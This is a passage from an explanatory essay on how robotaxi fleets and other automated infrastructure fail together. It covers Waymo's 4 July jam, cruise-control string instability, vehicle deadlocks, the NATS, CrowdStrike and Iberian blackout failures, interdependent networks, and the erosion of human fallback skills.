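Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars were already struggling with the growing traffic and crowds before the fireworks began, and that by the end of the show they were stuck in travel lanes (quoted in KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026). Waymo said that many of its cars drove away once the congestion cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and had to be towed.

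An electric car's motor uses no energy while the car stands still, but a robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning keep running. Waymo doesn't publish how much power they draw. If they draw 3 kilowatts, a car with a 90-kilowatt-hour battery at 10% charge could stand for three hours before the battery ran out. A car with so little charge would normally drive to a depot, but on 4 July it would have had to go through the jam to get there.

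A car waiting for traffic to clear, or for advice from remote staff, can move off when it gets what it needs, but a car with a flat battery stays where it is until someone removes it. The tow trucks were caught in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The jam drained the cars' batteries, and the dead cars lengthened the jam, which delayed the tow trucks further while more batteries ran down. Cars that had started the evening with similar charge could also run out at about the same time, although none of them had a fault.

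Other Waymo cars made the obstruction longer by queuing behind it. At Lake and Arguello Streets, a line of them sat behind one disabled Waymo instead of driving round it. In SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a resident describes human drivers slowly realising that the line wasn't moving and overtaking the cars one at a time, with a queue behind them reaching far into the Presidio. Another line of stalled Waymo cars blocked Edie Road, which connects to a roundabout inside the Presidio. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, had seen this before and said that "the rest turn into paperweights" if the first car in a line doesn't know what to do.

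Remote staff might have been able to guide the cars behind the disabled one. But many people in the area reported losing phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco, and the cars may have lost their connection too. Waymo has not said whether they did.

It is much harder to establish how far the cars caused the jam and how far they were caught in it. Lurie's letter blamed them for "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill". According to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026), Uber told the city's supervisors that a few obstructions can affect a whole network where there are few ways in and out. Uber reported that at 9 p.m. 66 per cent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, twice the level on a busy air-show day the previous October. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure does not identify what slowed the traffic. Most of the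 crowd had probably not left by 9 p.m.

The city's transport officials blamed the crowd more than the stalled Waymos. Viktoriya Wise, who directs the streets division of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, said the transport system "simply could not handle the volume of people". *Lack of good transit is the real culprit* (2026), an opinion piece in Streetsblog SF, puts most of the blame on poor public transport, although it also criticises Waymo. One bus passenger told KQED that her bus moved less than a block in 45 minutes, and blamed drivers who broke traffic rules with nobody there to direct them. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's board of supervisors, called the stalled Waymos only one part of a "stew of bad things".

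This suggests that a severe jam would have formed without any robotaxis, and that the stalled cars made it worse at a few narrow points and prolonged it. The times and positions of each stopped car, which Waymo presumably has, would help to test this.

### How a small slowdown grows

Cars can also hold up traffic while all of them are moving and working as designed. When a driver brakes slightly, the driver behind notices a moment later. By then the gap has shrunk, so that driver may have to brake harder. The next may have to brake harder still, until someone far back stops for no visible reason.

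A line of cars is "string stable" if a change in speed shrinks as it passes from car to car, and "string unstable" if it grows. Suppose the first car slows by 2 metres per second and each car behind it slows 1.1 times as much as the one in front. The tenth car behind the first slows by 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 metres per second. If the cars were travelling at 30 mph, the twentieth would stop. If each car instead slowed 0.9 times as much as the one in front, the tenth would slow by only about 0.7 metres per second, though a passenger would hardly notice the difference in how any one car responds to the car ahead.

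Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, shows where the factor comes from. In a simple version, the car's acceleration is

a = k₁(g − Tv) + k₂(u − v)

Here g is the gap to the car ahead, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. T is the time gap that the system aims for, so Tv is the desired distance. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. Ignoring delays in the sensors and brakes, a line of identical cars is string stable if

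k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and a time gap of one second, the left side is 1.1, so the line is unstable. With a gap of two seconds, it is 2.4, and the line is stable. But at 20 metres per second, the longer gap would cut a lane's capacity from about 2,700 cars an hour to about 1,500, if each car takes up 7 metres when standing. A manufacturer could keep the short gap and make the car react more strongly to speed differences, but many passengers would find the ride jerky.

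In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) drove seven 2018 car models sold in the United States, from two manufacturers, for more than 1,200 miles behind other cars. Because they had no access to the manufacturers' software, they fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and used it to calculate whether a line of such cars would be string stable, meaning that a change in speed would not grow as it passed from car to car. All seven models were string unstable. In road tests behind a pace car that changed its speed, each following car braked harder than the one before, and the cruise control amplified the first disturbance up to sixfold, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation.

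Those cars are now eight years old. In 2021, Biagio Ciuffo and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published tests of a line of newer cars from several manufacturers and also found commercial cruise control to be string unstable. Neither study tested a robotaxi. An automated driving system can detect several cars ahead, which should help it react earlier, but the operators do not appear to have published comparable tests of their fleets. A wave also needs a long line of moving cars to build up, so the danger is greater on freeways than on city streets, where traffic signals break up such lines every few blocks.

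### Evidence that automated cars can calm traffic

Human drivers are often string unstable as well, so a well-designed automated car could improve on them. In 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues published an experiment in which the drivers of more than 20 cars followed one another around a single-lane circular track in Arizona. Within minutes, waves of stopping and starting appeared without any obstacle. The researchers then switched one car to automatic speed control. It held a steady speed close to the average and let the gap in front of it grow and shrink, and the waves died down. Fuel use across all the cars fell by up to 40 per cent.

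A circular track suits this method because nobody can overtake the controlled car or cut into the gap it leaves. In November 2022, a group of universities and companies called CIRCLES tested the method in a much larger trial on a real road. The group put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where hundreds of cameras track passing vehicles. A human driver steered each car. The researchers had trained some of the speed controllers in simulation, using recordings of traffic on the same road.

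In 2025, members of the team from the University of California, Berkeley, reported that drivers close behind the controlled cars appeared to use roughly 15 to 20 per cent less fuel. That is a smaller effect than on the track, and the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers estimated fuel use from the cars' movements on camera instead of measuring it, and they had no identical rush hour without the controlled cars for comparison.

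The cruise control tests and the wave-damping trials are compatible because the commercial systems are designed to keep one driver comfortable and at a safe distance, while the researchers designed theirs to smooth the traffic behind. *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem*, published by Vanderbilt University, reports the conclusion of Vanderbilt's Dan Work, who helped lead the cruise control tests, that the systems then on sale could not yet overcome the human habits that cause such jams. The university expected that better-designed ones could. Shared software magnifies either result because every car in the fleet has the same amplification factor, so a thousand cars could all damp waves at a factor below 1 or all make them slightly larger at 1.1.

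### Cars that wait for one another

Cars can get stuck in what computer scientists call a deadlock, a circular wait in which each car has stopped for another and none can move until one breaks its rule about yielding. Human drivers usually get out of it with a wave of the hand, or because one of them loses patience. Two copies of the same driving software may keep making the same choice, so neither moves.

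*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches in simulation for deadlocks between automated cars. Most testing can't reveal these deadlocks because it puts only one automated car among scripted traffic. STCLocker places several cars with the same driving system in one scene. In the basic example, one car is going straight through a junction, another is turning left across its path, and each stops to let the other go first.

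The tool has to recognise a deadlock from the outside, because the driving software doesn't report why a car has stopped. It draws a "wait-for graph", in which each automated car is a point and an arrow from car A to car B means that A is waiting for B. It adds the arrow when A has been nearly stationary for a minimum time and the two cars' predicted paths conflict. If the arrows form a closed loop, the tool records a deadlock. Otherwise, it scores how close the cars came to competing for the same piece of road at the same moment, then alters their routes or starting times and keeps the changes that bring them closer to a conflict.

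The researchers tested two driving systems in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Roach drives with a trained network, while OpenCDA consists of separate modules and lets the cars communicate. STCLocker produced 188.2 deadlock scenarios in total, presumably an average over repeated runs, compared with 58.8 for the better of two existing methods. One generates scenes at random, and the other looks for a wider range of faults among several automated cars.

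These numbers measure how well the tool searches, so they don't show how often robotaxis deadlock on real streets. The scenes are chosen to provoke conflict, and both driving systems are research software.

In at least one widely seen standoff, filmed on a San Francisco street in December 2025, two Waymo cars stopped in the road after touching and a third could not get past. Waymo said the two cars were empty and had made light contact during a multi-point turn on a crowded dead-end street, and that its roadside crew drove them back to the depot, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The third car was waiting for the other two, but they were waiting for people, so this wasn't a deadlock in the strict sense.

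In the queue at Lake and Arguello on 4 July, each car was waiting for the one in front, and the first was disabled. A test that looks only for loops, where cars wait for each other in a circle, would not detect this queue. To catch this kind of failure, developers would also have to check how long a car waits behind an identical car before treating it as an obstacle.

### Shared routes

A fleet can overload a street without any car stopping. Suppose 60 robotaxis set off from the same place at the same time and can take either of two streets, each with room for 10 extra cars a minute. The trip normally takes 10 minutes on the first street and 12 on the second. If the dispatch software sends every car down the first street, the last one takes 16 minutes. If it sends 40 cars down the first street and 20 down the second, no car takes more than 14. Software that keeps reacting to the latest travel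 times can make delays worse. If it responds to the 16-minute trip by sending the next 60 cars down the second street, the last of them takes 18 minutes.

Navigation apps already direct human drivers, but a driver can ignore an app. The operator of a driverless fleet has more control, which can help or harm the city. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, model ride companies that run driverless and human-driven cars side by side. In their model, a driverless car takes the quickest route to a pickup, but the company may send it on a slower one with the passenger aboard, for example to avoid congestion. They expect that such coordination can reduce traffic jams. But an operator can also profit from adding to congestion, because it earns the fare from a trip through a crowded district while everyone on the street shares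 the delay. The paper cites earlier research in which companies in pursuit of profit sent too many cars to busy areas and made congestion there worse.

Fixed restrictions can concentrate cars too. In October 2021, residents of a dead-end part of 15th Avenue in San Francisco told the television station KPIX that Waymo cars, which then carried safety drivers, kept coming there to turn round, with as many as 50 on some days. Waymo said the cars were obeying restrictions on through traffic in nearby streets. Turning there made sense for each car, but because all the cars used the same map and rules, they all turned in the same place.

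Waymo made a similar change on a far larger scale when it withdrew its cars from freeways across the United States in November 2026. The company told KPBS that its service was continuing on surface streets (*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). Across the whole fleet at once, any trip that would have used a freeway now had to go through local junctions. Waymo has not published how many trips this affected, so it is unclear whether it noticeably slowed other traffic.

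## The same failures in electricity, air traffic control and computer networks

In August 2023, a single flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for British airspace. In July 2024, one faulty file crashed millions of computers around the world. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in about 90 seconds. AI caused none of these failures, but they are useful evidence about robotaxis because a robotaxi fleet has similar weaknesses, and their causes are much better documented than those of the Wuhan outage.

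### A backup that ran the same software

NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, uses software to turn airlines' flight plans into route details for its controllers. A second copy takes over if the first fails. At about 8:30 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The resulting *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what happened next.

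The software had to work out where the flight would leave UK airspace. It had the airline's original plan and a longer version with waypoints added by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic coordinator. It searched the longer version for an exit point and accepted only one that also appeared in the original. The first two candidates were not in the original. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain. The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it.

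The designers had made the software disconnect itself after an impossible result like this, so that controllers would not receive bad data. When it did, the backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected too. All this took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, so a fire or a broken computer would probably have stopped only one of them. But they ran the same program, so both failed on the same plan.

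NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer's programmers missed this requirement. The system then processed more than 15 million flight plans before a combination of conditions exposed the mistake. With 95 per cent confidence, that record shows only that the failure rate was no higher than one in 5 million plans. The system had been in service for about five years, so that rate would still mean a failure roughly every two years.

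Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 at busy times. Flight restrictions limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11 a.m. and to 30 by 1 p.m. Repairs were slow because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and disconnected. One engineer took an hour and a half to travel in from home because the restart could not be done remotely. NATS did not call the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

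NATS lifted the last restrictions at 6:03 p.m., but some passengers did not finish their journeys until the following weekend. The failure affected about 700,000 people, of whom 300,000 had their flights cancelled and 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure.

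The NATS software was conventional code, written by hand. Its failure shows that a second copy of a program gives no protection against an input that makes the first copy fail. The same is true of a second copy of a neural network, but the NATS failure can't be used to estimate how often a driving system will meet such an input. The NATS software also detected a problem and stopped, whereas a neural network that misreads a scene may give a wrong answer without any warning.

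### One file sent to millions of computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install to detect attacks. In 2024 it released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also updated the software by sending out small files describing new methods of attack, which reached every connected computer at about the same time.

One of these files caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the files could contain rules with 21 fields, but the program on each computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this did no harm because every rule the company sent accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The company's tests also accepted anything in that field. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent the first rule that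 required a particular value there. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. The company had further reason for confidence because four earlier rules of this type had worked, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). But none of the four had used the last field, so they hadn't tested what would happen when a rule did.

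CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. CrowdStrike's program loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 per cent were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

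CrowdStrike regarded its file as configuration data, not program code, but the file still crashed the computers. A robotaxi operator could make a similar mistake by releasing new driving software to a few cars first but sending map changes and settings to the whole fleet at once because they seem less risky or more urgent.

CrowdStrike's product includes AI models that detect attacks. The company says the faulty file was separate from them, but this is not the finding of an official inquiry. The incident shows how quickly a central update can spread an error, and an update to an AI model could spread one the same way. But if the update made the model only slightly worse, the problem would be harder to notice than a computer crash, as Waymo's school-bus defect was.

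### Equipment that disconnects to protect itself

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 resulted from several interacting weaknesses, according to a 49-member expert panel whose findings were published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators. The most important weakness was poor control of voltage, which rose too high.

Operators control voltage largely through "reactive power", energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. A power plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while a long transmission line that carries little current raises it.

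Shortly after noon, power flows in the grid began to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left some lines carrying less current, which raised the voltage. Soon after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

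Power plants have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage is high enough to damage equipment. At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, one of these devices disconnected a transformer near Granada, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost at once by 928 megawatts in several provinces, according to the slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Without them, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The last link to France failed at 12:33:24.

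The protective devices had little margin for error. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some plants had to stay connected only up to that level. Owners of other plants had set the devices to act at a lower voltage than the rules permitted, or without the delay that would have kept the plants connected through a brief spike.

The grid's automatic defences worked as designed, but they were built mainly to handle a shortage of electricity. Disconnecting some customers restores the balance between supply and demand in a shortage, but it does not lower an excessive voltage and can raise it, because the lines then carry less current. Operators also had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand, and about 42 per cent of its capacity was unconnected at 12:32. The panel recommended automating this equipment because the cascade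 developed faster than people could respond.

More than 50 million people lost power. Digital Substation, a trade website, puts the lost load at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Portugal's grid was back after about 12 hours. In Spain, operators tried and failed to restart several regions from their own power plants, so they re-energised them from neighbouring areas. By 7 a.m. the next day, supply had returned to 99.95 per cent of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

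A power plant that disconnects at high voltage resembles a robotaxi that stops when it is unsure. Both actions protect the individual plant or vehicle but make the rest of the network harder to manage. The blackout shows that simple devices following fixed rules can cause this problem on their own, and the panel's published causes do not include AI. The blackout provides no evidence on whether AI controllers would do better or worse. As with cruise control, that would depend on whether their designers trained them to protect one plant or to steady the whole grid.

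### When power and communications need each other

Modern power grids rely on communication networks for measurements and commands, and communication networks need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), published in *Nature* in 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues proposed a simple model of what can happen when each network depends on the other.

The model has two networks of equal size, one of power stations and one of communication nodes. Each power station has a partner in the communication network, and neither works without the other. A power station or communication node also stops working if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. When some power stations fail, their partners fail too, which can cut other communication nodes off from the main part of their network. Those nodes then stop working, and so do their partner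 power stations. Failures continue to spread between the two networks until no more nodes fail or none are left.

For large networks with randomly placed links, a short formula gives the result. Let p be the share of power stations that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per station, and g the share still working at the end. For a power network that doesn't depend on another network,

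g = p(1 − e^(−kg))

The expression in brackets is the chance that a station has at least one link to the working part of the network. If the two networks depend on each other, the station and its partner both need such a link, so the expression is squared:

g = p(1 − e^(−kg))²

With an average of four links per station, the formulas give these results:

| Power stations lost at the start | Still working, independent network | Still working, interdependent networks |
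|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The independent network shrinks gradually as more stations fail. The interdependent networks do only slightly worse at first, but between 38 and 39 per cent they go from partly working to complete collapse. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) points out that near this threshold the damage spreads slowly before it accelerates. A small intervention during the slow period might stop the collapse.

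The standard example is the blackout that affected nearly all of Italy on 28 September 2003. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), which has the same title as the 2009 paper, attributes it to power stations shutting down after the communications servers they depended on lost power. The official European investigation gave a different explanation in 2004. A transmission line in Switzerland failed after touching a tree, a second line became overloaded, and the remaining lines into Italy disconnected within seconds. Without imports, Italy did not have enough electricity, and many of its power plants disconnected earlier than they should have. This sequence does not require a communications failure, so the blackout is weak evidence for the model.

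Engineers have also questioned the model itself. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated the Polish power grid, using equations for how electricity flows. They removed 5 per cent of its 2,383 nodes at random and varied how much of the grid was connected to a communication network. They tried three designs:

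- **Reliable backup power.** Communications kept working when the grid failed. More connections made the grid more robust.
- **Imperfect backup power.** Communications could fail in areas that lost electricity. More connections still made the grid more robust.
- **Immediate dependence.** Generators and customers lost power as soon as their communication node failed. More connections made the grid more fragile.

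Communications helped in the first two designs because the control centre could see an overloaded line and reduce supply or demand before it failed. The model by Buldyrev and colleagues includes the harm a connection can do but not this benefit. Korkali and colleagues consider the design with immediate dependence unrealistic because engineers normally try to prevent such dependence.

Power grids can still be fragile. In the same study, the Polish grid on its own was much more vulnerable when the researchers simulated electricity flows than when they used a simple model in which failures spread between neighbours. When a line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload some that are hundreds of miles away. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) reports that Italy's actual network was robust against total failure, but that parts of it were very vulnerable. Valdez and colleagues,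 who include Buldyrev, accept that such models are simplified, and that they show how a collapse could happen but do not predict how a particular grid will behave.

### A fleet that needs electricity and a mobile signal

A robotaxi fleet needs both networks, but they can function without it, so the back-and-forth collapse in the model doesn't directly apply to the fleet. The greater danger is that a power cut also takes away the mobile service the cars use to get help.

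Suppose a city's electricity and mobile service are each unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once for about 30 seconds a year on average. If mobile service is down for half the time that the power is out, both are down for more than four hours a year. An operator who assumed independence would underestimate this overlap by a factor of about 500.

Mobile service may fail hours after the power does. Traffic signals without batteries go dark at once, and robotaxis start to send more requests for help. Mobile masts usually have batteries, so the requests still get through, although the network may be crowded with other users. If the power cut outlasts the batteries, the cars lose contact as well. In San Francisco in December 2025, the connection seems to have held, so the city experienced only the first stage. The Iberian blackout disrupted traffic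 signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula, but neither Spain nor Portugal had a robotaxi fleet to observe.

The designs that Korkali and colleagues tested suggest that the effect of relying on the mobile network depends on what a car does when it loses its connection. If the car stops wherever it is, relying on the network makes the fleet more fragile, as in the design with immediate dependence. If the car can drive safely to the kerb by itself and uses the connection only for advice, the connection can make the fleet more robust. Waymo says its cars can do this, though if hundreds pull over at once, they may not all find space.

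The fleet can also slow the repair of the networks it needs. Technicians may have to bring generators to mobile masts or reach a damaged substation by road, and the fleet's cars can block their way, as the Waymo car blocked firefighters at the burning substation in San Francisco. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout found that failed voice communications at power plants and local distribution companies slowed the recovery. It recommended that grid operators and key power plants have at least 24 hours of backup communications independent of public networks, Power Magazine reports.

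### Where AI advises and where it controls

AI systems already help run other infrastructure, mostly by advising people. People can reject a forecast or recommendation, but only if they have time to check it. A system with direct control changes equipment settings itself, so people can only intervene afterwards or switch it off.

**Electricity.** In Britain, the national grid's control room uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output, and its engineers decide how to respond. In July 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that California's grid operator planned to test Genie, a generative AI program that would read reports of equipment outages for the operator's staff. Genie's supplier hoped it would eventually make some decisions itself. Software already controls large batteries more directly. Tesla's Autobidder combines forecasts with automated trading to decide when to charge batteries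 and when to sell their power.

Google's Green Light project uses driving data to recommend changes to traffic signal timings, which a city's engineers can adopt or ignore. Surtrac, first installed in Pittsburgh in 2012, controls signals directly and adjusts them second by second to approaching traffic. It uses automated planning, an older branch of AI, rather than a large neural network.

Some British water companies use machine learning to predict how high the water in a sewer should be after rain. If a sensor shows a higher level, the software warns staff of a possible blockage, and they decide whether to send a crew. Treatment plants can also let software adjust the air supply to their tanks, but there seems to be no public count of how many plants let AI do this without approval.

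In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms and found that 55 per cent of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse. This could happen even if a person approved every trade, because the people approving them would all be receiving similar advice.

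Operators can later hand control to a system that at first only advised them. In 2016, Google began using AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and staff entered the settings by hand. They found this laborious, and by 2018 the system was adjusting the cooling itself, within safety limits and under human supervision. Operators can also hand over control because people can't act quickly enough. In Spain, little more than a minute passed between the start of the rapid voltage rise and the loss of the grid, too little time for operators to read a recommendation and act on it.

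Engineers usually back up control systems with simpler protections. In many countries, traffic signals have a separate monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects a dangerous combination, such as conflicting greens. Drivers then take turns. This works well for a single faulty junction. But if a central system sent the same bad instruction to every junction, the monitors could switch hundreds of them to flashing lights at once, which would prevent crashes but leave the city without normal traffic signals.

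## How dependence removes the fallback

An automated system's fallback is whatever people, skills, vehicles and procedures can take over when it fails. A city that relies on driverless cars for years gradually stops paying for its fallback, so an outage of the same length does more harm later, even if the cars are as reliable as before.

The harm can grow quickly. If all of a city's robotaxis stopped in the evening rush, for example, their passengers would switch to taxis, buses and private cars until those were full.

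| Stage of dependence | Robotaxi trips per hour | Spare places in other transport | People left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 7,000 | 13,000 |
| Late | 50,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |

Between the middle and late stages, robotaxi trips grow 2.5-fold, while the number of people left waiting in each outage grows 3.6-fold. Even if the operator halved yearly outages over the same period, the number of people left waiting each year would nearly double.

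San Francisco was still at the early stage during its blackout, with people driving nearly all the other vehicles. No robotaxi outage has hit a city at the later stages, so most of the evidence about those stages comes from other fields.

### What a city gives up

Some residents will stop driving, and others will never learn. In the United States, the share of 16-year-olds with a driving licence fell from 46 per cent in 1983 to about 25 per cent in 2014, according to Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan. The fall shows how much driving habits can change in a generation, though robotaxis did not cause it. Professional drivers are harder to replace, and London's taxi drivers, for example, typically spend three to four years learning the city's streets.

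Private cars sit parked for most of the day, which is wasteful but provides a reserve in an outage. In 2015 the International Transport Forum simulated Lisbon and found that shared self-driving cars and a metro could provide nearly the same trips with about a tenth of the cars. The reduction comes from removing idle cars, so the city would have far fewer seats if everyone needed to leave at the same time.

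The effect on buses is less clear. Michael Graehler and colleagues estimated in 2019 that bus ridership in large American cities fell by 1.7 per cent for each year after ride-hailing companies such as Uber arrived. But Jonathan Hall and colleagues found in 2018 that Uber raised ridership at the average transit agency by about 5 per cent after two years. If robotaxis do take passengers from buses, agencies will probably cut routes and drivers, and they can't restore either in an evening.

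A manual procedure can also remain in place while traffic grows beyond what it can handle. When Britain's flight-planning software failed in 2023, staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but far too slowly to keep up.

### Bainbridge's argument

Skills can fade even in people whose job is to take over when the automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly using the control rooms of industrial plants as examples. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can only automate tasks they know how to specify, so the operators still have to do the rest, including handling emergencies nobody foresaw.

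Operators who watch a computer run a plant do not get the daily practice of running it by hand, so their physical skills deteriorate, especially their sense of how much to adjust a control and when. When they take over, they overcorrect, and the plant's output swings above and below its target. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

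Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by changing something and watching the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer without warning can't do this. Operators also can't prepare by watching the screens all day, because even a motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

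Bainbridge also reports a worry that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, who had skills that later operators would not have. A robotaxi company is in a similar position today, because the crews it sends to drive stalled cars away learned to drive in ordinary cars and probably still drive them at home.

She suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise in a simulator. But a simulator can't prepare them for specific faults that nobody has anticipated, so they also need to practise general strategies. Operators at the most reliable plants get the least practice, so those plants may need to spend the most on training.

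Bainbridge supports parts of this argument with earlier experiments but does not measure how much skill people lose to automation. Later studies of pilots and doctors have tried to measure this loss.

### Airline pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to move the controls, and finally by hand without that display.

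The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. While arriving at the airport on autopilot, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases. When they flew by hand without the display, they did so in 7 of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying by hand without the display.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to work out where they were and what to do next. The researchers took away the computer that normally follows the route and had them navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned early in their careers but none had practised recently.

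| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made no errors in this part of the test. The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, but many did not keep checking their charts to see what came next.

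The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly switching off the system that warns of them. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew so slowly that they set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve these reasoning skills by closely following what the automation does. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight made more navigation errors, and this tendency accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors between pilots. But pilots who daydream may simply be less careful, with or without automation.

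The study was small, and it can't show how much the pilots' skills had declined because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. The copilot had instructions not to point out mistakes, although a real copilot would do so. The pilots had also thoroughly learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for people trained differently.

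If driving skills fade the way flying skills do, a person who has not driven for years may still steer well but misjudge a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Someone who grew up with robotaxis may never have learned either skill.

### Doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. Whether the AI was on depended on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

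The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it.

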